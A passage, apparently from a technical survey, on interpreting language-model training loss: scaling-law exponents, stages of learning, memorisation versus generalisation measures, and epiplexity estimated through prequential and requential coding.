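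The order of learning also gives some evidence of what the falling loss reflects. The model learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a short context before those that needed hundreds of tokens of context. It learned general web text, books and papers first, then mathematics, then code. Scheibner and colleagues likewise found that loss at long contexts improved later in training. But a drop in one token's loss doesn't show what the model learned, which could be a rule of grammar or a memorised phrase.

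### Predicting the exponent from the text

To explain why learning times follow a power law, Wang and colleagues suggest that complex patterns are more numerous than simple ones but that each occurs less often, so the model takes longer to learn them. They don't test this directly. Cagnetta and colleagues predict the exponent of the data term from two statistics of the text. Their theory covers cases where the amount of data limits the loss, rather than model size or compute.

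One statistic describes how quickly the conditional entropy approaches the entropy rate as the context grows. If the gap after n tokens is proportional to n^−γ, a larger γ means that the benefit of context runs out sooner. The other statistic describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. For each pair of token types, the researchers compared how often the two occur n tokens apart with how often they would if they were independent. They summarised all these differences in one number, the largest singular value of the table, which falls roughly as n^−c. (The paper writes β for c.)

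The argument has four steps:

1. With P training tokens, the measured pair frequencies have random errors proportional to 1/√P.
2. The model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than this error. Since correlations shrink as n^−c, the longest distance the model can use grows as P^(1/(2c)).
3. The model quickly learns to use everything within that distance. Its loss is therefore close to the conditional entropy at that distance.
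4. The gap above the entropy rate at distance n is proportional to n^−γ. Substituting the distance from step 2 gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2c)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both statistics on TinyStories, a collection of AI-written children's stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Collection | γ | c | Predicted exponent γ/(2c) | Fall in excess loss with ten times the data |
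|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 28% |

They then trained models from scratch on increasing amounts of each collection. The loss fell at about the predicted rate until how far back the model could use the text approached the length of its context window. The predicted exponent for WikiText is fairly imprecise, with an error of ±0.025.

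A more demanding test compared the learning curves for different context lengths n. These curves differ a lot because longer contexts need more data before they help. The theory predicts that the curves will overlap if the amount of data is divided by n^(2c) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They did so on both collections, which is better evidence than a single matching slope because it tests γ and c separately.

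#### What the match implies

Within the tested range, the fall in loss mostly tracks how far back in the text the model can use context. On TinyStories, doubling that distance takes about 3.4 times as much data. The gain therefore comes from real regularities in the text, and it also appears on text outside the training set.

The match also gives some evidence about how the model learns. Step 3 requires fast learning within the usable distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect n-gram models and shallow networks to fail at this, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length. If they are right, the models in their tests did something more efficient than storing a separate prediction for every sequence, though we can't tell from the theory what it was.

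The tests reached distances of only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than the contexts current models use. On WikiText, the correlations fell in two stages, and the researchers used only the part up to about 32 tokens. They also estimated γ from the losses of trained models, although several architectures gave consistent values. Their main fits apply a power law to the loss itself rather than to its height above a floor, so the good match is not evidence about the entropy rate.

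Step 2 can't hold for every source. In a source made of two random bits and their XOR, no two symbols are correlated at any distance. The argument would imply that a model can't learn the rule from any amount of data, but a model that uses three symbols together can. Language has many pair correlations, which may be why Step 2 works there.

### The route through Zipf's and Heaps' laws

A power law in the loss doesn't require growing use of context. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives such a law from word frequencies.

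Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to k^−a. Dębowski takes a to be a little above 1. Under fairly broad conditions, this leads to Heaps' law, in which the number of different words in a text of t tokens grows as t^b, with b = 1/a. New words keep appearing, but the number of new words per token shrinks as t^−(1−b).

If each new word brings some information that nothing earlier in the text could have revealed, then even an ideal predictor with t tokens of context has a loss that exceeds the entropy rate by at least an amount proportional to t^−(1−b). This bound is a version of Hilberg's conjecture. A model trained on t tokens can do no better than an ideal predictor that has all of them as context, so its excess loss can't shrink faster than this rate either.

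Dębowski illustrates the argument with the Santa Fe process, in which each token names a position on a fixed, infinite list of coin tosses and gives the toss at that position. The positions are chosen according to Zipf's law. A toss adds 1 bit to the loss the first time its position comes up and nothing after that. If b is 0.8, ten times as much data lowers the excess loss by 37%. The model learns each toss in one step, as in the table of 1,024 tokens, while the average loss falls smoothly.

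In the simplest version of this process, the positions are drawn independently, so the order of the tokens doesn't matter. There is no grammar, and the best predictor just keeps a list of the tosses it has seen. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the fall in loss to a model becoming able to use longer and longer stretches of text, whereas here the loss falls because the model stores more and more unrelated facts. Both mechanisms produce a power law, so we can't tell from the shape of the loss curve which one is reducing a model's loss.

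Dębowski proves upper limits on the exponents, while Cagnetta and colleagues predict their values. With b = 0.8, an estimate from compressing large collections of text, the data exponent can be at most 0.2 and the model-size exponent at most 0.25. Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 and 0.076, well within those limits. The values Cagnetta and colleagues predict are also well within the limits, which become 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText because their γ corresponds to 1 − b. Dębowski notes that published exponents vary a great deal, even within single papers, and doubts that theory can explain all of the variation.

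### Stages that the loss does not show

If the average loss hides what happens to individual tokens, it may also hide changes inside the model. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes by measuring how freely the weights can move without raising the loss. A loss landscape is called degenerate when the weights can move in many directions with little or no effect on the loss.

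Their measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. It describes how the volume of the region of weight settings near a minimum with loss at most ε above it changes as ε shrinks. The volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. For a single weight w with loss w², the region has width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A lower coefficient therefore means a more degenerate landscape and, roughly, a simpler model.

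Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a real network. The researchers estimated the coefficient by taking small, noisy steps around each checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rose on average. Wherever the estimate briefly levelled off during training, they marked the end of one stage and the start of the next. In a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters, this gave five stages:

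| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the in-context gain appeared |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

This method can locate a change before anyone knows what to look for. Finding out what changed takes separate experiments, and for the last stage those found nothing. The results show only that the stages coincide with changes in the model, despite the word "Drives" in the title, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the question of cause to later work. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, while most checkpoints come from the middle of training. However, similar stages did appear in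 runs with other seeds.

A result from a second, smaller model matters more for judging predictive gain. The model had about 50,000 parameters and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its context. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its predictions kept improving on sequences typical of its training data but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Its method was becoming less general, and the loss on ordinary test data would not have shown this.

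### A flat curve can be far from its floor

A model may still have more to learn when its loss stops falling. To check, one needs the true probabilities. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) created a case where these are known, using images rather than text. They trained a normalizing flow, a generative model that can calculate the exact probability of an image, for each of three classes of animal photograph (cats, dogs and wild animals), then generated new images from the flows. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that a generated image belongs to each class, so the researchers could split any classifier's loss into entropy and excess.

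They report that the total loss seemed to flatten because the entropy made up most of it, while the excess kept shrinking as a power law in the number of training images. Their figures for the animal images don't fit this explanation. The entropy is only 0.012 nats, while the excess loss of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, fell from 0.160 nats with 100 training images to 0.026 with 40,000. The total therefore fell from 0.172 to 0.038 nats, and about two-thirds of what remained was excess.

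If the floor is constant, a fall of 0.02 nats in the excess lowers the total loss by 0.02 nats too. But when the floor is high, that fall is a small fraction of the total, so it is easy to miss on a graph or mistake for noise. This is a problem for language models, where the floor is probably most of the loss.

A loss curve can flatten while a model still has much to learn. Another classifier in the study, the vision transformer ViT-B-16, shows this more clearly. Its excess loss was 0.131 nats with 100 images and 0.117 with both 10,000 and 40,000. More data had stopped helping, though about 90% of the loss was still excess. These curves compare models trained on different amounts of data, not checkpoints of one run, but a flat curve during training is just as ambiguous.

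### Tracking loss by token class

Fitting a curve to every token takes many checkpoints and a lot of computation. A less demanding method is to sort the test tokens into classes and track the average loss of each class. This works for checkpoints of one model or for different models with the same tokeniser.

Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) uses this method to compare two 7-billion-parameter models trained on closely matched data with the same tokeniser. Olmo 3 is a standard transformer, in which every layer can access any earlier token. Olmo Hybrid replaces most of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which process tokens from left to right and keep a running summary of fixed size.

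Olmo Hybrid had a lower loss on most kinds of token. Its lead was about 0.04 on content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and about 0.02 on function words such as "the" and "of". (The post doesn't give a unit, but the figures are probably in nats.) The lead nearly vanished on closing brackets, though not on opening ones, and shrank towards zero as the model had to repeat longer runs of earlier text. This makes sense, because attention can look up an exact earlier token, while a fixed-size summary loses detail.

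Ai2 then compared three smaller models with 1 billion parameters: a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model. The hybrid did best on content words that were not repeats, followed by the recurrent model and then the transformer. The recurrent model did worst on repeated tokens. These differences appeared early in training, and the overall loss didn't show them.

Two models can have the same overall loss but different abilities. Suppose a quarter of the tokens in a test text are repeats. Model A has a loss of 1.2 bits on repeats and 4.0 on other tokens, while model B has 1.5 and 3.9. Both average 3.3 bits per token, but A is better at copying and B is better at predicting the other tokens.

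Researchers should choose the classes before looking at the losses, because with enough possible groupings, one will show a striking pattern by chance. Classes also overlap. Content words are rarer than function words and may repeat less often, so a difference between the two could be an effect of frequency. Ai2 checked for this with a regression that estimates the effect of each class while holding such factors constant.

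Grouping tokens by how much context they need is especially useful for comparing checkpoints of a single model. Wang and colleagues define this amount as the shortest context that gives 90% of the predictive performance of the full context. If a model is learning to use longer stretches of text, its loss should level off on short-context tokens while still falling on long-context ones. If it is mainly storing separate facts, the clearest difference should be between common and rare tokens, even among those that need the same amount of context.

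## Telling generalisation from memorisation

Suppose a training sentence has a surprisal of 60 bits at one checkpoint and 35 at the next. The model may have learned rules that make many similar sentences more likely, or it may have stored this particular sentence, and either could produce the same 25-bit drop. To tell the two apart, a researcher can score sentences that follow the same rules but never appeared in training. Their surprisal also falls if the model has learned the rules, but not if it has only stored the training sentence.

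### A language with a known grammar

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) made this comparison with an artificial language. Its 60 tokens belong to six categories of ten, labelled A to E and U. Each sentence has one token from each of A to E, in that order, and a U token at the beginning or end. This allows 2 × 10⁶ sentences, all equally likely.

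A model that has learned nothing gives each token a probability of 1/60, so encoding a sentence takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorised none of the training sentences gives each grammatical sentence a probability of 1 in 2 million, so encoding one takes 20.93 bits. The grammar therefore saves 14.51 bits per sentence, or 2.42 per token. Predicting every token's category with certainty would save log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits per token, or 15.51 per sentence, but the grammar leaves the position of U open, which adds back 1 bit.

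No model can average less than 20.93 bits on fresh sentences. If a training sentence costs less, the model has partly memorised it. (A model's probabilities are never perfectly even, so one sentence may cost slightly less by chance. An average over many sentences is more reliable.)

The training set contained 50,000 of the 100,000 possible ABCDE strings, each with all 20 ways of adding a U token, which makes a million sentences. A model that had memorised this set perfectly would divide its probability equally among those million sentences, giving each a surprisal of 19.93 bits. Memorisation can therefore save only 1 more bit per training sentence on average. But it would give every held-out sentence zero probability and therefore infinite surprisal.

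The researchers trained three small transformers for a million steps. At first, the surprisal of training and held-out sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three. In the smallest model, both stayed near that level. In the two larger ones, surprisal later fell below that level for training sentences and rose above it for held-out sentences, most of all in the largest. By then, almost every training sentence had lower surprisal under the largest model than a typical held-out sentence. Runs with two other seeds showed the same pattern.

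In this experiment the model generalised first, and memorisation later undid part of that generalisation. But the design favours this order, because every sentence gives evidence of the grammar, while no sentence repeats until the model has read the whole training set once, which takes about 7,800 steps.

In a second language, any of 50 "M" tokens could come before any of 50 "N" tokens. The researchers averaged the model's vectors for the M tokens to create an artificial token that appears in no text. Early in training, the largest model predicted an N token after this artificial token. Much later, it still gave N tokens high probability after real M tokens but very low probability after the artificial one, so it had lost the general category.

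### Measuring memorisation in bits

Ordinary text has no known grammar to set the baseline, so *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference model to represent general knowledge. The paper separates generalisation, which is information about the process that generates the data, from unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular dataset. If encoding a sentence takes 60 bits with the reference model and 45 with the model under test, the 15-bit difference counts as unintended memorisation.

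To measure how much a model can store, they trained models on random strings. These contain nothing to generalise from, so every bit saved is memorised. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapt the method to random labels and give the total as

memorised bits = Σ (log₂ V + log₂ p)

where V is the number of possible labels and p is the probability the model gives to the correct one. With 1,000 random labels and 64 possible values, guessing costs 6 bits per label. A model that averages 0.5 bits has memorised 5,500 bits. The researcher then makes the dataset larger until this total stops rising, which gives the model's capacity.

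Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models have a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Song and Ye found 0.785 bits per parameter with small transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who used made-up facts. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), Nguyen, Norman and Reddy found 0.5 to 1 bit with random binary sequences.

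Part of the spread in these estimates comes from differing definitions of memorisation. Nguyen and colleagues count a 100-bit sequence as memorised once the model predicts 90% of its bits correctly, then credit the model with all 100 bits. They warn that their figure may depend on this threshold, the learning rate and the architecture. The estimates are best read as the amount stored under a particular training procedure. Still, in each of these studies that varied model size, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

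Even at the highest estimate, 3.6 bits per parameter, memorisation can explain only a limited part of an average gain. A model with 70 billion parameters could store 252 billion bits, or 0.18 bits per token when spread over 1.4 trillion training tokens. The loss for a model of that size is about 2.7 bits per token. This limit assumes text without repeats, because a stored passage reduces the loss each time it recurs. The loss on a single memorised passage can still fall almost to zero, as it probably did for Llama 3.3 on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

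A model that learns new training text faster and faster may only be getting better at memorising. Nguyen and colleagues replaced all their random sequences with new ones halfway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model memorised some of the new sequences after seeing them once. Its attention heads had learned a reusable way to identify a sequence from its opening bits, although the sequences had no structure.

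### Does generalisation wait until the model is full?

Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger datasets and found that the models memorised until their capacity was full. With still more data, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. The 2025 version of the paper called this the start of "grokking", generalisation that appears long after a model has fitted its training data. The 2026 ICML version, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the finding but drops the term from the abstract.

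Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott dispute Morris and colleagues' account because their own models generalised from the start of training. Both results can be right, because Morris and colleagues compared datasets of different sizes, not checkpoints of one run. A model that had not learned the grammar would need about 35 million bits to store a million sentences at 35.44 bits each. The largest of Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott's three models had roughly 200,000 parameters, enough to store about 0.7 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. The data would have been about fifty times its capacity, and Morris and colleagues expect models to generalise when the data exceed their capacity.

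Song and Ye tested this more directly. They trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime, using half of all possible problems for training and the other half for testing. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise every training answer, yet they generalised without delay. A model therefore doesn't have to fill its capacity before it can generalise, at least on this task.

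One explanation for delayed generalisation is that learning the rule competes with memorising the data. Researchers measured how long each model took to learn division and how long it took to memorise the same amount of random data. Small models learned division faster than they memorised the random data. Larger models memorised much faster, and delayed generalisation became consistent at roughly the model size where the two times were equal, though with a systematic offset. By their fit, random data that would fill a tenth of a model's capacity takes about 37 passes to memorise, while data that would fill half takes about 3,100.

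Wrong answers in the training data make it easy to see whether generalisation or memorisation comes first. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had false answers. By step 4,000, the model predicted the first digit of the true sum for almost all of these problems, although it had only seen their false answers in training. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the false digits. They do not claim that generalisation always comes first, and mention grokking as a counterexample.

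In real language models, memorisation can start early. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues studied the Pythia models, whose checkpoints and training data are public, in *Don't Forget!* (2026). They chose passages that the final model could continue word for word for 32 tokens. By step 10,000, in the first tenth of training, a 1-billion-parameter model already predicted over 80% of the tokens in these continuations, almost twice the rate for comparison passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much memorisation happens during or even before basic generalisation.

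Some of those early correct predictions may not come from memorisation, because the passages a model ends up memorising may already be easier to predict. But the order could still differ from that in the artificial language, because a model can memorise a frequently repeated passage before it learns a difficult rule. It will usually learn a rule that every sentence illustrates before it memorises specific passages.

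### Testing a model for memorisation

The easiest test compares the fall in loss on training text with the fall on held-out text from the same source. Suppose the training loss falls from 3.5 to 2.6 bits per token and the held-out loss from 3.6 to 2.9. Of the 0.9-bit gain on training text, 0.7 carries over to new text and 0.2 does not. If the held-out text overlaps with the training data, the gap between the two gains will be too small. A few memorised passages can also go unnoticed in an average over many tokens.

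For a single string, the ideal comparison is with the same model trained without that string. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, call a string contextually memorised once the model's loss on it drops below the lowest loss reached when training without it. If that lowest loss is 0.8 bits per token and the loss when training with the string is 0.2, the memorisation score is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. An older measure, counterfactual memorisation, uses the loss without the string at the same point in training. Late in training that loss may have risen again, say to 1.6 bits, which would raise the score to 0.875. Both measures require a second training run for every string, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate the loss without the string by using similar test strings.

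A fixed threshold needs no second run but can be badly wrong. With a threshold of 0.2, Ghosh and colleagues found no memorisation in a high-entropy language and almost total memorisation in a low-entropy one. Reciting a passage word for word does not prove memorisation, since a model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having stored the list. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed 1,000 sequences from a model's training data, and the model trained without them could still reproduce a significant number exactly.

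Random strings avoid this problem because no rule predicts them. The researcher inserts a random string, called a canary, into the training data and checks how highly the model ranks it among all strings of the same form. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), an audit of models that predict people's movements, gives the standard measure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the inserted string)

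A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the model ranks the inserted number first among them, the number's exposure is 29.9 bits, and if it ranks 1,000th, the exposure is 19.9 bits. A number that was never inserted would average about 1.4 bits by chance. Inserted sequences like this, called canaries, measure how easily a model stores arbitrary text, which may not match how much ordinary text it has stored.

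Paraphrases test whether a model has stored the wording or learned something about the content. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same corpus, but inserted extra passages, up to 256 times each, into the data for one model of each pair. For some sentences, they chose one of two paraphrases at random and inserted only that one. The random choice matters because one version may be easier to predict if it is more natural English. The model without insertions is a good reference model because it has the same size and nearly the same training.

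Suppose the two models give these results for one pair of sentences:

| Sentence | Without insertion (bits) | With insertion (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted wording | 45 | 38 | 7 |
| Paraphrase | 44 | 41 | 3 |

Three bits of the gain also appear on a wording the model never saw, and the other four are specific to the inserted wording. A weaker reference model would distort this comparison, because some of the difference would come from the better model's general knowledge of English. If the reference model had also read the sentence, the comparison would understate memorisation.

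Wei and colleagues also trained models on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models memorised a passage less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger corpus. Models could also forget passages that stopped appearing partway through training. A test on one model is therefore weak evidence about another model trained on more data, even if the passage appeared equally often in both corpora.

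### When prediction needs memorisation

Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that some memorisation is necessary for good prediction when many cases are rare. For example, no rule gives the year a particular village church was built. If 500 years are equally plausible, encoding the year takes about 9 bits. A model that memorised the year from one training document saves those 9 bits on every new text that mentions it. The saving appears on held-out text and survives paraphrasing, so it would pass both tests for generalisation. Wei and colleagues likewise note that memorisation helps with tasks that depend on factual knowledge.

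Ghosh and colleagues trained language models on artificial languages for many passes. When the loss on new strings was lowest, the models had contextually memorised nearly all the training strings of one language and a sizeable share of another's. The researchers conclude that a model cannot learn a language optimally without memorising some training strings, but this result shows only that the two happen together. When they temporarily dropped the training strings with the lowest loss, contextual memorisation fell and the loss on new strings stayed about the same or improved, so at least some of the memorisation was unnecessary.

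Memorisation can also depend on what a model has generalised. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, cites evidence that models memorise particular sequences most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. The paper suggests that a model early in training may not have learned enough about language to encode a passage word for word.

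Du and colleagues found that a model's recall of memorised answers can depend on an intermediate reasoning step. They trained a model on facts such as "Adam is mentored by Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", then asked who Adam's mentor had a crush on. Some of the training answers were false, and the model memorised them. When the researchers removed the information about the mentor from the model's internal state, it became worse at recalling the false answers too, even though a lookup table could return those answers without working out who the mentor was.

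## Separating learned structure from residual randomness

Testing on held-out text can show that a gain generalises, but not how much the model had to learn to achieve it. Bits per token measures only what the model still fails to predict. Models trained on two different datasets can reach the same loss even though one learned a single simple rule and the other learned millions of patterns. To distinguish these cases, a researcher also needs to know how many bits it takes to describe what each model learned.

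### Description length in two parts

The minimum description length principle prefers the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. That description has two parts, the model and the data encoded with the model's probabilities:

total length = length of the model + log₂ 1/P(data given the model)

Without a model, 10,000 symbols from the two-state chain that flips with probability 0.1 take 10,000 bits. If 60 bits are enough to state the rule and the flip probability, the symbols then take about 4,690 bits, for a total of 4,750. A model that stores the whole sequence takes 10,000 bits itself and needs no more for the data. The shorter description splits the sequence into 60 bits of structure and about 4,690 bits of randomness.

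The length of a neural network is harder to measure. A billion 16-bit weights take up 16 billion bits, but so do the weights of an untrained network of the same size, which a short program and a random seed can reproduce exactly. Researchers therefore describe the training that produced the weights rather than the weights themselves.

### Encoding a model through its training

Prequential coding uses a sender and a receiver that start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of training text using its network's current probabilities, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train on that batch in exactly the same way, so their networks stay identical, and they repeat the process with the next batch. At the end, the receiver has all the training text and the trained model.

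The total code length is the sum of the losses on each batch, measured just before the model trained on it. This total includes bits for both the text and the model. Subtracting the bits that the final model would need to encode the same text gives an estimate of the model's share.

Suppose five batches of 1,000 tokens have losses of 10, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits per token. Sending them takes 26,000 bits. Sending the same tokens with the final model would take 15,000 bits, at 3 bits per token. The difference, 11,000 bits, is the estimated length of the model. On a graph of the loss, this is the area between the curve and its final value.

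Each batch is new to the model when it is scored, so memorising random text adds nothing to the area. For fresh coin tosses, the loss stays at 1 bit and the area is zero. If the model trains on the same text more than once, memorisation can add to the area.

### Adding a limit on computation

Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity by adding a time limit to the two-part description. They consider only programs that can calculate the probability of a dataset, and generate new samples like it, within T steps. Among these, P* is the program with the smallest value of

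|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the whole dataset and E is the average over possible datasets. The epiplexity S_T is the length of P*. The time-bounded entropy H_T is the second term for the same program, the bits of data it leaves unpredicted.

A sequence of fair coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives the right probabilities. The alternating sequence has almost none of either. These results hold without a time limit, but the result for pseudorandom numbers depends on one. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. If a 128-bit seed produces a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits, since the seed determines everything. But the million bits are still unpredictable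 to anyone without the time to try all the seeds. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the output, while the epiplexity stays close to a constant.

Proving that anything has high epiplexity is harder. "From Entropy to Epiplexity" shows that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. The paper acknowledges that this is very little, far below its estimates for natural data. The evidence that text contains a lot of structure in this sense comes from measurements on trained networks.

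### Two ways to estimate it

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search over neural networks. The easier of their two estimates is the area from prequential coding:

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

Here Zᵢ is batch i, Pᵢ is the model just before training on batch i, and P_M is the final model. The paper gives two reasons why this estimate is not rigorous.

One problem with the formula is that it subtracts one upper bound from another. The argument for it uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. The complexity of the model equals that of the data and model together minus that of the data given the model, up to small terms. Real codes can be longer than the shortest program, so their lengths give only upper bounds on these complexities. If the true lengths are 100 and 60 bits, the model's complexity is 40 bits. Codes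 of 105 and 90 bits would give an estimate of 15 bits, which is too low.

The other reason is that the identity does not carry over to programs with limited time. It implies that a program of about the right length exists, but that program might take far longer to run than training did.

The second estimate, requential coding, avoids both problems by describing a training run that anyone can replay. It relies on the receiver not needing the original training text, because any text with the right statistics would train the model about as well.

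1. A teacher model trains on the real data, and the researchers save checkpoints along the way.
2. At each step, a teacher checkpoint generates some text and a student model trains on it.
3. The sender encodes this text for a receiver who already has the current student. On average this takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, plus a small overhead.
4. The sum of these costs over all steps is the length of the student model.

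If the student already makes the same predictions as the teacher, the text takes almost no bits to encode, however random it is. Prequential coding takes 1,000 bits to encode a batch of 1,000 coin tosses, but this method takes only a few, so there is no need to subtract the randomness afterwards.

For either estimate, the researchers then find the combination of model size and training length that gives the shortest total description within each compute budget. They take the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy from that run. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and encoding the dataset takes about 2N more per token.

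Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The prequential estimate, which is computed from the loss-curve area, is usually several times larger than the requential estimate, but the two mostly give similar rankings of datasets. Finzi and colleagues recommend the prequential estimate for rough rankings, especially when a loss curve already exists, and requential coding when accuracy matters.

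Even an exact code length for a trained network is not exactly the epiplexity, because the definition refers to the best program of any kind, while the search covers only transformers trained in a standard way. A better program that nobody has tried could be shorter or longer than the network.

### The area under a power law

If the loss follows a scaling law, the area has a simple formula. The floor and the term for model size stay constant during a run, so they cancel when the final loss is subtracted. That leaves the data term, (u/D₀)^−β after u tokens. Over a run of D tokens,

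area = ∫₀^D (u/D₀)^−β du − D × (D/D₀)^−β

The integral equals D₀^β D^(1−β)/(1−β), and the second term equals D₀^β D^(1−β). Since 1/(1−β) − 1 = β/(1−β),

area = β/(1−β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

Finzi and colleagues show that, as compute grows, the best number of training tokens approaches the number of tokens in the dataset being encoded, so D can stand for both.

If β = 0.5, D₀ = 10⁶ tokens, D = 10¹⁰ tokens and the floor is 2 bits per token, the three factors are 1, 10³ and 10⁵, so the estimated structure is 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes. The floor accounts for 2 × 10¹⁰ bits of randomness, two hundred times as much. The model's final loss is 0.01 bits per token above the floor, which adds another 10⁸ bits to the time-bounded entropy. More data could remove some of these bits, so "random" here means only that this model could not predict them.

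A hundred times as much data would give ten times as much structure and a hundred times as much randomness. Structure therefore makes up a smaller share of the total as the dataset grows, even though the model keeps learning.

Finzi and colleagues use the Chinchilla fit for real language, with β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens. With a trillion tokens and unlimited compute, the formula gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits (11 gigabytes) of structure, about 3% of the total description. Their fitted values for 32 × 32 pixel images give about 5 × 10⁹ bits.

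The formula gives a large estimate when β is small or D₀ is large. Either one means that the loss falls slowly, so slow learning counts as a sign of rich data.

### Simple rules, different amounts to learn

Elementary cellular automata make good test cases because their rules are tiny and fully known. A row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes in steps. Each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules.

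Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the row at the start. The starting row determines the answer exactly, so the ordinary conditional entropy is zero for every rule. The results for three rules were very different:

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
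| 30 | Does not improve | Highest | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the flips cancel out and the pattern has moved 48 places to the right, which is easy to learn. Rule 30 is chaotic, and the models learned no shortcut. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, so a model can learn many partial regularities without predicting everything.

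These results support the distinction between structure and randomness, because the high loss on rule 30 and the moderate loss on rule 54 reflect very different amounts of learning. They also show that the amount learned is not a property of the source alone, since all three programs are about equally short.

A model may even need more structure than the program that generated the data contains. In a second experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for only 4 steps on 32 cells and hid up to 5 of the starting cells from the model. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible value, but the compute needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. This fits a strategy of trying all 2^h possibilities and discarding those that conflict with the cells seen so far. The estimated epiplexity rose with h, although hiding cells barely changes the generating program.

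In a third experiment, the model received part of the transition table of an eight-symbol Markov chain and then predicted a sequence from that chain. Epiplexity was highest when only some of the table was missing. The model then had to use the given probabilities and estimate the others from the sequence, while the generating program estimates nothing. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a detective novel, where the author can pick the murderer first but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues.

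### Chess in two orders

An ideal predictor needs as many bits in total to predict X and then Y as to predict Y and then X. With limited computation, the order can matter a lot. A model given two large primes can multiply them to predict their product, but a model given the product first would have to factorise it to predict the primes.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on games from the website Lichess. One set of models received the moves of each game followed by the final board position, and the other received the position first. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but the reverse is much harder.

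The board-first models ended with higher loss and higher estimated epiplexity. At small compute budgets there was no difference, perhaps because the models had learned only surface patterns that both orders share. The researchers then fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models were about equally accurate at finding the best next moves in difficult puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

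The moves-first model had the lower loss in bits per token even though it had not learned more, so loss alone is not enough to determine which model has learned more.

The result is weaker as evidence that higher epiplexity causes better transfer. In the evaluation task, the model is given a board and must judge it, which resembles the board-first format. The moves-first format puts the board last, so models trained on it never had to predict anything that follows a complete board. The puzzles consist of move sequences, which suits the moves-first models better. Format could therefore explain why the board-first model did better on only one of the two tasks. Testing both models on positions presented in a format new to them would help show whether epiplexity or format explains the difference.

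### Text, chess and images

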